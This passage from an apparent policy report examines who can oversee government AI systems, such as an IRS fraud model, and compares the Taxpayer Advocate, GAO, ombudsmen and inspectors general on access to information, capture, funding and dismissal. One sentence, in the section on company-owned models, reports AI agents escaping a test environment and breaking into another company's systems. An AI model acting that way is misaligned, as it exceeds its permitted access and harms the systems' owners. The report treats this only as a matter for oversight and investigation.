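- legal advice that the IRS's lawyers had given to other units
- information she needed to analyse wider problems for her reports to Congress

The last two refusals would probably hinder oversight of an AI system the most. If the IRS's lawyers had advised that the fraud model could hold refunds without explanation, the Advocate might never see the advice. No statute expressly entitles her to the model's test results either. In 2019 Congress required the Treasury to give her "statistical support" for her annual report, but that covers studies, compilations and the review of information she already has.

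She also has trouble getting independent legal advice. Since 2015 the IRS has not let her hire lawyers into attorney positions, so she recruits them as "legal administrative specialists", a title that many good candidates avoid. The IRS's own lawyers do advise her, but their office must settle its disagreements internally and present a single position, so they are unlikely to help her argue that their reading of the law is wrong.

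The National Taxpayer Advocate has asked Congress for an express right to all the data, documents and legal advice she needs. In February 2026 Senators Crapo and Wyden introduced a bill that would grant most of this. According to a client alert on LexBlog, the IRS would normally have two weeks to hand over what she asked for, and Congress would be told if it failed to. Her staff could attend meetings at the taxpayer's request, and she could hire her own attorneys.

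GAO has much stronger rights on paper. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every federal agency must give GAO the information GAO requires about the agency's activities, and GAO may inspect the agency's records. If an agency stalls, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send a written request. The agency's head then has 20 days to say what the agency is withholding and why. GAO can then report the refusal to the president, the White House budget director, the Attorney General and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can sue, and the court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt.

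GAO can't sue over foreign intelligence records or records that a statute specifically keeps from it. The president or the budget director can also block a lawsuit by certifying that disclosure could be expected to substantially impair the government's operations and that the record falls within one of two exemptions from the freedom of information law. These exemptions cover internal deliberations and law enforcement, and the second might apply to a fraud model. Tax confidentiality is less of an obstacle, because the tax code separately gives GAO access to returns for its audits of the IRS, though GAO must protect them as strictly as the IRS does.

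An agency can still make GAO's rights slow and difficult to use. GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026) examined the access that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting programme, had to agencies' computer systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that the review covered six agencies, two of which challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO could not establish the full extent of the access or whether staff had followed the security rules. It is much harder to establish why a model flagged a tax return than who logged in to a system.

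GAO also met resistance under President Biden. In 2024 it complained that his Education Department had "regularly delayed" handing over information, and members of Congress had to intervene, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. A right to records seems to work best when someone in Congress wants the information.

Ombudsmen can compel evidence too. Sweden's constitution requires officials to give the parliamentary ombudsmen the information they ask for and gives them access to the authorities' documents. Legally, an ombudsman with a royal commission's powers, like the one in New South Wales, may be able to see more of a fraud model than the Advocate, who works in the same agency as the people running it. But formal investigations are rare in New South Wales, so the ombudsman would seldom use those powers on a complaint about an AI system.

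### When a company owns the model

The case for putting the overseer inside the agency often rests on the idea that insiders see more of an AI system. That is plausible if the agency built the system, but an agency that bought its system may not be able to see much of it either.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can obtain, not by where they work. An organisation that uses another company's model typically has the logs, prompts and settings but not the weights or training data. An agency that buys in a chatbot is in this position. The Advocate could usefully look up what the chatbot told a taxpayer, but she couldn't get the training data from the IRS if the IRS had never had it.

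Working on site at the company that built the model doesn't guarantee access either. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

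GAO also has less power over private companies than over agencies. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or the company's agreement already gives it access. An agency that signs a contract without an audit clause could therefore limit what GAO sees for as long as it uses the product. An ombudsman with the powers of a royal commission, which can call private witnesses, may be able to summon the company directly, but would still need to know what to ask for.

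Companies reasonably object that auditors might leak their trade secrets, but Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries gave auditors some confidential information. Auditors may not need a copy of the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests companies' face recognition models through an interface that protects the models themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, including having auditors work in secure rooms on the company's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

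Without such terms, an audit can be very limited. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The auditor it hired reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently evaluate the data or the models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced models. A government customer has more bargaining power than a researcher, but mostly before it signs the contract.

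### Knowing how the agency works

An oversight office inside the agency is more likely to hear about a contract before the agency signs it. When Congress debated the Advocate's office in the 1990s, members wanted it inside the IRS so that it would have immediate access to information and planning, according to an article by former Advocate Nina Olson, quoted by the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The Advocate could ask before a launch how the fraud model will handle newly married people, while GAO might arrive two years after it.

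Insiders also know things about the data that nobody has written down. A field labelled "date received" might hold the date on which a clerk scanned the form. Staff who disagree with a model might release refunds with a code intended for something else, so that the official count of overrides is far too low. An outside auditor could analyse that count correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Raji and colleagues describe social scientists who obtained data from Facebook but could not decipher it, partly because it had no clear guide to what the fields meant.

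The Advocate's staff also have the advantage of seeing both the taxpayer's account of what happened and the agency's record of it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see real behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. A case advocate gets some of both, which is how the Taxpayer Advocate Service could connect employers' delayed pandemic credits to a wrong date in the IRS's records.

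A good tax specialist can recognise a wrong date, but may not know how to test whether a model's scores are reliable, or what to ask the engineer who says they are. The Advocate has research staff, but most of the office's work is on individual cases. Insiders also can't count on the agency to know what AI it has. GAO found omissions in the IRS's inventory of its AI uses.

The agency may also lack expertise, and an inside overseer can't learn much about a model from colleagues who don't understand it. Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, report that fewer than 1% of US graduates who specialised in AI went to work for the government, and that the IRS relied on temporary staff for some of its data science. Audit offices in twelve countries have also found that government bodies there need stronger staff skills.

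### How outsiders make up the difference

Outside offices can hire engineers and rely on others for local knowledge. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, and such a team can work on one agency's fraud model this year and another's chatbot the next. An advocate who oversees a single agency would struggle to keep such specialists busy. Training also seems to matter. Raji and colleagues cite a study of factory suppliers in which better-trained audit teams found significantly more violations.

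Outsiders depend on interviews to learn about the agency. They can ask a clerk what "date received" means, but only if they realise that the field might record something else. An office that returns to the same agency every year will learn many such details that experts hired for one project would probably miss. Perhaps the best team to audit the surname model would be an outside engineer and a case advocate who had handled a few dozen of the held refunds.

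AI tools could take over some of the reading. Language models can now read large amounts of code and explain what it does, which would be useful in an agency with decades-old programs. They could also read the free-text notes on 20,000 held refunds, which no audit team would do by hand, and pick out the ones that mention a wedding.

Audit offices have begun to use AI, though mostly for other purposes. Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 institutions across 14 countries and the European Union for *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, an OECD paper from May 2026, and concluded that adoption was still at an early stage. According to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 87% of these institutions had at least one AI tool in production and 67% had a formal AI strategy. Adoption can be at an early stage despite the 87% figure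 because that figure includes institutions with only one working tool, and many of the tools were small or still on trial.

Most of the AI uses Heyaca and Pallotta describe help with traditional audit work. Auditors use AI to look for unusual payments in procurement and financial records, predict which bodies are likely to get into difficulty, extract data from documents, and draft, summarise and translate. An office can do all of this well without knowing how to examine a benefit agency's model. The document tools are the most relevant because they could help an auditor review thousands of case files.

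The obstacles were fragmented data, incompatible systems, uneven infrastructure and a shortage of technical staff. Better language models might ease the staff shortage, but they can't read code that the agency or its supplier won't hand over. GAO must also protect tax records as strictly as the IRS does, so its auditors can't simply paste the held returns into a commercial chatbot.

Auditors also have to be able to defend their findings. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), who presides over the European organisation of audit offices, warned that an audit may not stand up legally if nobody can trace how an AI tool produced its conclusions. If an AI tool indicated that the fraud model penalised newlyweds, the auditors would still have to find the rule in the code, or retrieve the returns and check the surnames themselves.

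## How working close to an agency affects judgement

Suppose a researcher in the Advocate's office finds that the fraud model holds refunds because people have changed their surnames, and she has to decide how strongly to object. The engineers who run the model are her colleagues. One of them spent an afternoon explaining the data to her, and she will need their help with the next problem. She might write a blunt report anyway, or she might sincerely conclude that 20,000 late refunds are acceptable because the model stops a lot of fraud.

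Capture usually means that a regulator has grown too friendly with an industry. Margo Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA* describes a kind in which an overseer grows too close to her own colleagues. Schlanger, a law professor, worked under this pressure herself when she ran the civil rights office of the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011. Even without a bribe or a threat, an overseer may go too easy on the agency because she likes her colleagues, needs them for information, hopes for promotion, or helped design the system she now has to judge. A reform that deals with one of these pressures can leave the others in place.

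### Careers at the IRS before and after 1998

Until 1996 the IRS Commissioner picked the agency's ombudsman from its career staff and could remove the ombudsman at will. When Congress first wrote the office into law in 1988, it asked for an annual report on how well the IRS served taxpayers. But the ombudsman had to produce it with the Assistant Commissioner who ran taxpayer services, according to *Evolution of the Office of the Taxpayer Advocate*.

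In 1996 Congress renamed the ombudsman the Taxpayer Advocate and let the Advocate report to Congress independently. The law gave less independence to the problem resolution officers, who handled taxpayers' cases in the regional and local offices. They stayed in the local chain of command, and the Advocate had no line authority over them. An officer might have to tell a district director that his staff had seized the wrong person's wages, and then depend on the same director for a good appraisal. Congress saw this danger, and the staff of its joint tax committee wrote that the officers should be independent enough to withstand "pressure from local revenue officers, district directors, etc." Congress thought it sufficient to say that the officers should take direction from the Advocate, but two years later it changed their reporting line.

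The 1998 law barred recent IRS employees from becoming the Advocate and barred the Advocate from working for the IRS for five years after leaving. The second limit probably does more to protect her judgement in office, because an Advocate who hopes to become a senior IRS executive has a reason to please the agency. Service in the Advocate's own office doesn't count as IRS employment under the law, so a career case advocate can still become the Advocate.

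Local advocates now report to the National Taxpayer Advocate, who appoints them, evaluates them and can dismiss them. Their telephone numbers and addresses are separate from those of the IRS. The United States Code requires local advocates to tell taxpayers at their first meeting that the office operates independently of the rest of the IRS and reports to Congress through the National Taxpayer Advocate. Advocates may also choose not to tell the IRS that a taxpayer has contacted them or what the taxpayer said. The duty to announce the office's independence is mainly for the taxpayer's benefit, but repeating it several times a week may also have some effect on the advocate.

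The 1998 law gives the Advocate authority over personnel decisions only in the local offices, although the conference report on the law describes that authority as covering any employee in her office. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2025) complains that in recent years IRS executives have reviewed and approved the performance ratings of her senior leaders. Leaders whom the IRS saw as "team players" could therefore get better ratings and bonuses than more assertive colleagues. She gives no example of this happening, and it would be hard to prove.

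This gap is a problem for oversight of AI. The law protects the careers of the local staff, who would get the married woman her refund. But it doesn't give the Advocate the same control over the careers of the researchers and policy staff in the national office, who would have to challenge the model itself.

### Colleagues and the information they control

Schlanger's *Offices of Goodness* (2014) describes in general terms offices like the one she ran. Congress or the president may want an agency to respect a value that its main mission tends to push aside, such as civil rights in a security department. One way to do this is to give the value its own office inside the agency. Schlanger calls any such value "Goodness". The Taxpayer Advocate Service fits the description fairly well, although its power to issue Taxpayer Assistance Orders makes it stronger than most such offices.

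A civil liberties office inside an agency can seldom give orders. It gains influence by joining working groups, clearing documents, giving advice and training, reviewing programmes, investigating complaints and reporting to Congress. It can fail through capture, or it can lose its influence because managers stop inviting it to meetings or ignore it when it attends. Avoiding one failure makes the other more likely. Schlanger observes that the more the office takes part in the agency's decisions, the more pressure it faces to approve whatever is under discussion.

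She thinks the main protection is the staff's own commitment, which fades. Someone who joins from a campaigning organisation gradually stops thinking like a campaigner. The civil liberties office at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic surveillance agency, started at a disadvantage because its first director recruited five people from within the NSA and only one privacy expert from outside. The director had sensible reasons, since outsiders could wait many months for security clearance and insiders could explain how the agency worked. A benefits agency setting up an office to check its AI would be tempted to staff it from its own data science team for similar reasons.

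Most of Schlanger's remedies concern whose approval the staff want. An office can send staff to conferences where advocates will ask them harsh questions. She thinks it would be even better to have enough jobs elsewhere for people with a record of defending civil liberties, so that standing up to the agency helped their careers. For someone who checks government AI, that could mean a later job at an audit office or a university. Such jobs were extremely scarce in the field Schlanger was writing about, and she did not claim to have tested the idea.

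The need for information can influence even a strongly committed overseer. The law professor Shirin Sinnar's *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015) draws on interviews with more than forty people, many of them current or former overseers. She found that internal advisers need the trust of an agency's leaders to see documents and keep their place in meetings. They earn that trust by being moderate, and sometimes by defending the agency in public. Schlanger did so in December 2011, when she wrote to the New York Times that an editorial had given her department too little credit for improving immigration detention. She may well have been right, but an office that depends on an agency's goodwill always has a reason to defend the agency in public and little reason to criticize it there.

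A legal right to information reduces this dependence without ending it. In 2007 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to give the civil rights office the records and access to staff it needed, but didn't give the office subpoena power. The department's inspector general's office has stronger rights, but Public Citizen reports that it told congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" its work and had withdrawn or refused access to at least eight databases. The inspector general could take this complaint straight to Congress, whereas the civil rights office needed clearance for its testimony.

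### Advising on a system and then judging it

Many oversight offices inside agencies advise on a policy while the agency develops it and then investigate complaints about it. An adviser who accepted the threshold at which a fraud model holds a refund would later have to decide whether that threshold was too low. Even an adviser with no past decision to review may get used to asking how to improve a policy and stop asking whether the agency needs it.

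Sinnar's best example is the policy that let US border officers search travellers' laptops and phones without any suspicion of wrongdoing. After civil liberties groups and some members of Congress objected, the department asked its civil rights office for an assessment. The office recommended some procedural changes, which the department accepted, but concluded that requiring suspicion could be "operationally harmful" with no matching benefit to civil rights. Its support for the security claim was one sentence about success stories that began with an officer's hunch. Sinnar found no sign that anyone had checked those stories against the data. The public saw the assessment only after a freedom of information request, eighteen months after the office finished it.

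Sinnar discloses that she co-wrote an earlier report criticising these searches, so she was not neutral about the result. Her objection to the missing analysis is valid whether or not one approves of the searches. In the surname case, an embedded advocate could make the same mistake by accepting the fraud unit's claim that the rule catches invented employers and recommending a politer letter.

The civil rights office also reviewed fusion centres, where state and city police share intelligence with federal agencies. It reported that it was "unaware of any current civil rights or civil liberties violations" and suggested modest improvements. At nearly the same time, a bipartisan Senate committee analysed far more data and published a damning account of the intelligence produced with the department's support. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the office had not examined whether the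 centres were effective. But it was supposed to judge whether the department had balanced security against liberty, and it couldn't do that without knowing how much security the centres provided.

The office's purpose also shifted over time. At first it met with American Muslim communities to hear their complaints about counterterrorism policy. By 2010 it was also briefing them about terrorist recruitment, and in 2012 it claimed a "pivotal role" in the department's campaign against violent extremism. Sinnar calls this mission drift. Two of the office's former leaders went on to run this kind of work, one at the National Counterterrorism Center and the other in the department. Sinnar thinks some staff believed in the work, and that it also suited an office struggling for influence because the department's leaders plainly valued it.

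Some of the pressure came from Congress. At a hearing in 2010, Representative Jane Harman asked how outreach had prevented attacks. Schlanger answered that she ran a civil rights office and that its job was not to find informants, but Harman told her that the work was "not just a feel-good exercise". The office's officials testified at eight hearings up to 2013, and half of those were about working with communities to prevent terrorism. Reporting directly to the legislature won't keep an overseer to its purpose if legislators care mainly about the agency's other goals. A tax advocate could face similar pressure if Congress praised her chiefly for helping to stop refund fraud.

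Fear can produce the same behaviour as capture. ProPublica reports that in early 2025 several people in the civil rights office said they avoided words that political appointees might dislike, hesitated to open complaints on contentious cases, and described their job as keeping the department out of legal trouble. The department closed the office that March anyway. These staff knew what they were leaving out, though they would have looked captured from outside. Hiring more committed people would not have made the staff safer.

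### The case for closeness

The best argument for working closely with an agency is that it can stop some bad systems before they launch. An advocate at an early meeting about the fraud model could ask what happens to people who change their names. The engineers could run the model on last year's returns, find the problem, and add a check for recent name changes before a refund is held. The 20,000 people would never know they had been at risk. If the Advocate raised the fault only after launch, even skipping the proposal that normally precedes a Taxpayer Advocate Directive, the directive could take about nine months and still fail.

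The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, reviewing Schlanger's article for Jotwell, explains why merely taking part in an agency's discussions might have such an effect. Officials have limited time and attention, so they often neglect a value because nobody has mentioned it. Someone whose job is to mention it can change the outcome without any power to command. Agencies may also give way early because they expect the inside office to alert outsiders if they don't. Vermeule concedes that this does not help against deliberate abuse.

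Schlanger makes the same concession in *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, an article about the closure of her old office. She credits the office with a key role in improving the department's rules against sexual abuse in immigration detention and its help for people who don't speak English. During the first Trump administration, its staff also raised the alarm, first inside the government and then outside it, when officials separated families at the border without recording who belonged to whom. The staff could not stop a decision that those at the top were determined to carry out. Schlanger is defending her former office, but her examples are specific enough to check.

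It is hard to tell how often early advice works. Sinnar points out that internal advisers give it in meetings and confidential memos, through many small contributions, and that they may be least free to take credit when they have prevented a blunder. Published audits are much easier to count, so the visible record probably understates what insiders achieve, although an office that has achieved nothing can also claim that its best work was confidential.

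Sinnar provisionally concludes that internal advisers can improve compliance with existing rules and make small changes to a policy, but rarely persuade leaders to give up something they want. She studied national security, where officials expect to be blamed for any attack they fail to prevent. A tax agency has no comparable reason to hold on to newlyweds' refunds, so an adviser there might get the problem fixed just by raising it privately. The adviser would have a harder time with a fault that helps the agency meet a target. Michigan's food-aid agency, for example, is under pressure to reduce wrong payments, and wrongful denials don't count against it.

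### What inspectors general did and did not correct

In *Protecting Rights from Within* (2013), Sinnar examined five inspector general reviews of national security practices at the CIA and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. The reviews varied widely in independence and rigour.

The strongest inspectors general uncovered things that almost nobody else could have. The FBI had been using national security letters to demand personal records, and the law forbade recipients to reveal the demands. It had also used "exigent letters" to get telephone records without following any legal process. The Justice Department's inspector general revealed both practices, and showed how far the FBI had understated to Congress its use of national security letters. The FBI then stopped issuing exigent letters. People wronged by a hidden AI system are in much the same position as the telephone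 customers, who didn't know the FBI had their records and whose telephone companies had no reason to tell them.

Across the five reviews, inspectors general exposed illegal conduct that the courts had missed, ended some specific abuses and got agencies to change their procedures. Some middle-ranking and junior officials were held accountable, but senior officials largely escaped consequences, most victims received no remedy, and agencies kept most of their discretion. If the pattern held for the fraud model, an inspector general could expose the surname rule and perhaps end it, while a woman still waiting for her $3,000 would have to go to the Advocate.

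### Occasional checks from outside

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models the choice between an overseer who is close at hand and one who is incorruptible. Shareholders employ a manager who knows more about the business than they do, and they use auditors' reports to decide how to treat him. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. Under the best contract, the shareholders may rely on the internal auditor and send in an external one at random.

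Harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem in this model. Suppose an honest report would cost the manager $100. He would pay the internal auditor up to $100 to keep quiet, so the shareholders would have to offer the auditor at least that much to report honestly. Doubling the penalty would double the amount they have to offer. In a government office the bribe is rarely money, but a manager can offer a good rating or an invitation to the next planning meeting. Severe penalties for officials whose AI systems fail might therefore make those officials work harder to keep an inside overseer friendly.

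The model does not include the information disadvantage that outside overseers of an agency often have. In a simple example that adds it, using invented numbers, an insider notices 70% of the faults in an agency's AI systems but reports only half of those, which is 35% of all faults. An outsider examines 30% of the systems, notices 60% of the faults in them, and reports 95% of those, which is 17.1% of all faults (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.95).

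On these numbers, the insider does better alone, even though it reports only half the faults it notices. It stays ahead as long as it reports more than about 24% of them (0.171 / 0.70 = 0.244). The outsider does worse mostly because it can't examine every system, and it would have to examine about 61% of them to match the insider.

If the two work independently, the share of faults that neither reports is 0.65 × 0.829, or about 54%, so together they report 46%. If the insider worries that the outsider will find a fault it kept quiet about and ask why, and this raises the insider's reporting rate from 50% to 80%, the pair report about 64% of faults. The outsider's own discoveries then add 11 percentage points to the insider's original 35%, and the insider's greater candour adds another 17.

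| Arrangement | Faults reported if the two notice faults independently | Faults reported if the outsider notices only what the insider also notices |
|---|---|---|
| Insider alone, reporting half of what it notices | 35% | 35% |
| Outsider alone | 17% | 17% |
| Both, with no effect on the insider | 46% | 44% |
| Both, with the insider now reporting 80% | 64% | 59% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of shared blind spots. The totals fall by only a few points, but 30% of the faults now escape both overseers, however many systems the outsider examines. This could happen if both tested a model on the same records and those records left out changes of name. The overlap would be worse if the outsider looked only where the insider had already raised a problem, because it would then add nothing to the insider's 35%.

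The example also assumes that faults are spread evenly across systems, that the insider sees all the systems, and that all faults matter equally. The last assumption favours the insider, because an insider is probably most tempted to keep quiet about faults that would embarrass the agency's leaders. The rise to 80% is also assumed. The outsider would expose any given fault about one time in six, and whether that frightened an insider would depend on what happened to insiders who had kept quiet. Still, *Offices of Goodness* uses case studies to reach a compatible conclusion, that an inside office keeps its influence and its commitment only with outside reinforcement, whether from Congress, the White House, the courts, other agencies or campaigners.

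### How outsiders lose their distance

Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor never colludes, but governments can't assume that about an ombudsman or an audit office. A parliamentary ombudsman is chosen by a parliament whose majority usually supports the government whose departments the ombudsman investigates. If that majority chose someone it expected to be lenient, the ombudsman could be entirely independent of the benefits ministry and still reluctant to embarrass the minister over a failed AI system.

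Sinnar's study of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how politics can divide an outside body. The board is independent of the security agencies, and no more than three of its five members may belong to the president's party. In 2014 a majority found that the NSA had no legal authority to collect telephone records in bulk. The two members nominated at the request of congressional Republicans disagreed. Both had worked in the Justice Department to expand counterterrorism powers, and one also thought the board had emphasised oversight at the expense of building relationships with the agencies. They may have been right about the law, and nobody had to pressure them. But a president can usually get a majority from his own party on such a board fairly soon after taking office, so a few appointments could change its conclusions without changing its legal independence.

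Outsiders can also become dependent on an agency through ordinary work. An audit team that returns to the same ministry every year learns what the data fields mean from ministry staff, whom it would rather not offend. Rotating some of the team would help, though each rotation would lose some of the knowledge that made the visits useful.

Even a determined outsider may have to rely on the agency for the most important number. In its second report, on the interception of calls and emails, the board agreed unanimously that the programme was lawful at its core and valuable. But it could not fully assess how many Americans' communications the NSA was collecting, because of what it called a "present lack of knowledge". Two members thought the amount was probably significant. An audit office would have the same problem if it asked a benefits ministry how many people its model had wrongly refused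 and the ministry had never counted them.

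## Who can fund, dismiss or close the office

An oversight office that finds a fault and is willing to report it still needs staff to investigate and a head who can sign the report. Other officials usually control both. The legislature votes the office a sum of money each year, called an appropriation. In the US, the White House budget office then releases most agencies' money in instalments, a step called apportionment. Even with money, the office may need permission to hire and may have to rely on the agency's lawyers. Other officials can also dismiss its head or leave the post empty. A reorganisation can merge the office into another one, take away its duties or close it.

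| | Taxpayer Advocate | Inspector general of a large US department | GAO | Ombudsman, as the Council of Europe recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Congress, as part of the IRS's money | Congress, on a separate line; the White House budget office releases it | Congress; the budget office does not control its release | Parliament, after the ombudsman proposes a budget |
| Hiring | The IRS and the Treasury | The inspector general | The Comptroller General | The ombudsman |
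| Lawyers | The Treasury's legal division | The inspector general | The Comptroller General | The ombudsman |
| Removing the head | The Treasury Secretary | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on listed grounds | Parliament, on listed grounds |
| Closing the office | Congress | Congress | Congress | Parliament, or a constitutional amendment if the constitution created the office |

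No minister or president can lawfully abolish any of these offices alone (bottom row), but an office can be useless long before anyone abolishes it.

### The Taxpayer Advocate's staff and money

Congress usually sets aside a minimum sum for the Taxpayer Advocate Service within the IRS's appropriation, which stops the IRS from spending that money on something else. The office can still lose staff. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), its workforce fell from 1,971 employees in January 2025 to 1,475 in December, or by 25%. The IRS as a whole lost 27% of its employees.

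Those two figures suggest that nobody singled out the Advocate. The IRS lost 31% of its technology staff and 29% of its appeals staff, but less than 18% of its lawyers, who often argue against the Advocate. Most people who left the IRS that year took incentives to resign, so managers didn't have to decide which advocates to dismiss.

Even so, the work per person probably rose sharply. The 229,760 cases of fiscal year 2025 come to about 117 per employee using the January staff count and 156 using the December count. If the caseload fell by another 10.5%, as it did in 2025, each employee would still have about 139 cases, 19% more than before the cuts. These averages are rough because some employees do research or write reports and never handle a case.

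Cutting an agency and its overseer by the same proportion can leave the overseer overstretched, because a smaller agency can generate more complaints. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026) told Congress in June that IRS staff answered 20% fewer calls in the 2026 filing season than a year earlier, and that the amount of work waiting for manual processing grew by about 17%. People who can't reach the IRS are likely to try the Advocate next. Automated systems make the mismatch worse. A fraud filter can stop as many returns when the IRS has 74,000 employees as when it has 102,000, but fewer people can notice when it stops the wrong ones.

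The government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025 because Congress had not passed appropriations, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. The IRS furloughed most of the Advocate's employees for over a month. The IRS's automated enforcement can continue during a shutdown, but only employees the IRS has exempted from the furlough may help the people it affects. If a filter held the refund of someone who filed on the extended October deadline, that person could have waited until mid-November for a case advocate to open the file.

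The furlough also delayed the annual report, because hardly anyone was at work to write it. The report was due on 31 December and the office normally publishes it in the first week of January, but this one came out in the last week of the month, as the filing season was opening. No official interfered with the Advocate's right to send the report to Congress without prior approval, which is among her strongest protections. The delay of a few weeks did little lasting harm, but it shows that a right to report is worth less when the office cannot pay its staff.

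The law gives the National Taxpayer Advocate no fixed term and sets no grounds for removing her, so the Treasury Secretary, who appoints her, can presumably also dismiss her. In practice, the IRS and the Treasury have restricted her office more through hiring rules than through threats to her job.

From 2004 the Advocate's office employed its own attorneys with the IRS Commissioner's approval. In 2015 the IRS refused to let it replace some who had left, citing a Treasury directive that keeps attorney posts inside the Treasury's legal division. The Advocate asked the Treasury's acting General Counsel for an exception in a November 2016 memo, and the IRS then turned down another request. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, she also can't promote her current attorneys to higher-graded posts, which has encouraged them to leave.

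In 1998 the Senate passed a version of the IRS reform law that let the Advocate appoint her own counsel. The final law left the provision out, but the negotiators wrote in their report that they intended her to be able to hire counsel. The office relied on that sentence for years, until the Treasury's lawyers said that only a change in the statute could give her that power. The directive exempts the Treasury's inspectors general because a statute entitles them to independent counsel.

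The same gap between report and statute leaves the National Taxpayer Advocate without full control over careers in her national office. She points out that nobody would think it proper for IRS executives to set the bonuses of the inspector general's staff.

### The bill to strengthen the Advocate

The Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, the Crapo and Wyden bill that would give the Advocate a right to information, would also address several of these weaknesses. According to LexBlog's description of the February version, the fourth title would make the attorneys she hired report to her, though their legal opinions would not bind the Treasury. Her personnel authority would extend to the whole office, including researchers and policy staff. In a shutdown, the title would allow her office and the IRS to keep helping taxpayers in economic hardship and to carry out Taxpayer Assistance Orders.

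The shutdown provision would help a taxpayer who can't pay the rent because a refund was wrongly held. It might not cover a researcher studying why the filter held the refund, since research on a model isn't help for a particular taxpayer in hardship. The title also wouldn't give the office a separate appropriation or protect the Advocate from dismissal. A future IRS could still let a quarter of her staff go without replacing them.

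The bill is close to becoming law but could easily fail. The Senate Finance Committee approved it by 26 votes to 1, and on 30 September the full Senate passed it without objection by putting the text into H.R. 5349, a narrower tax bill that had already passed the House (Erb 2026, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*). The House therefore doesn't have to start again, but it must agree to the new text. Two weeks before the Senate passed the bill, House members had cast their last votes until after the November elections.

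The bill has 65 provisions (Cohn, *Senate passes Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act*, 2026) and hardly any organised opposition. In mid-September the House passed several bills on the same subjects, one by 408 votes to 17. On 10 November, the day after the House was due back, business groups were still asking it to act (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act*, 2026). If the House doesn't pass the Senate's text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill expires and its sponsors have to start again.

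### Three offices at Homeland Security

On 21 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed roughly 300 people, nearly everyone in three of its own oversight offices. The first was the civil rights office that Schlanger once ran. The second inspected immigration detention centres and took detainees' complaints. The third, the Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman, helped people who had problems with their applications for visas, work permits or citizenship.

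A department spokeswoman said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and called them "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Congress accepted some friction when it set up all three offices by statute, since an internal office that never slows anything down probably isn't checking much. If the department had a fair complaint about duplication or delay, it could have asked Congress to merge the offices or change their duties.

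The immigration ombudsman is the most worrying precedent for the Taxpayer Advocate, because its department sent the ombudsman's staff home even though Congress had given the two offices very similar protections. Each office helps individuals with a single agency's mistakes, looks for the wider causes, and sends Congress an annual report that no one in the department may review first. The immigration ombudsman also had the protection of sitting outside the agency it dealt with, in the department above it.

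The closures also removed a check on the department's use of face recognition, which the civil rights office had helped to oversee under a 2023 directive. A traveller may not know that a face recognition system has misidentified her, so a complaint form alone would not protect her.

Three advocacy groups sued in April 2025, arguing that the executive can't abolish what Congress has created. The department told the federal court in Washington that it hadn't abolished the offices, which still existed in law, and that it would bring in enough people to do what the statutes require. The dispute then shifted from whether the department could close an office to how small an office can be before it is effectively closed. The statutes list duties, such as reviewing complaints and reporting to Congress, but set no minimum staff. A handful of people can receive complaints but can't investigate hundreds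 of them. Into early 2026, the offices were running with a small fraction of their former staff.

A court can more easily order an agency to keep an office open than to run it well. By the time the court decides whether a staff of five is enough, the experienced investigators will have found other jobs. The lawsuit may therefore have preserved a useful legal basis for rebuilding the offices under another administration, but done little for the people who needed them in 2025.

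### The inspectors general

Inspectors general have their own lawyers and staff, and usually their own line in the budget, all of which the Advocate wants, but they are vulnerable to dismissal. On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 of them in short emails that cited "changing priorities".

The president can dismiss an inspector general but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice. After presidents gave only vague reasons for earlier removals, Congress amended the law in 2022 to require detailed, case-specific reasons. When the White House dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, it gave neither the notice nor the reasons.

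Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had plainly broken the law, but she did not reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, he could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

The ruling shows that the protection gives an inspector general only 30 more days in office and gives Congress an explanation. The explanation could still be useful if members of Congress are willing to spend that month asking whether the inspector general was about to publish something embarrassing. The president has since chosen successors for several of the posts, and the Senate has confirmed some of them, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at the Department of Labor. Party loyalty doesn't prove that an inspector general will be lenient, but it gives an outsider less reason to trust a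 favourable report on, say, a benefit system's fraud model.

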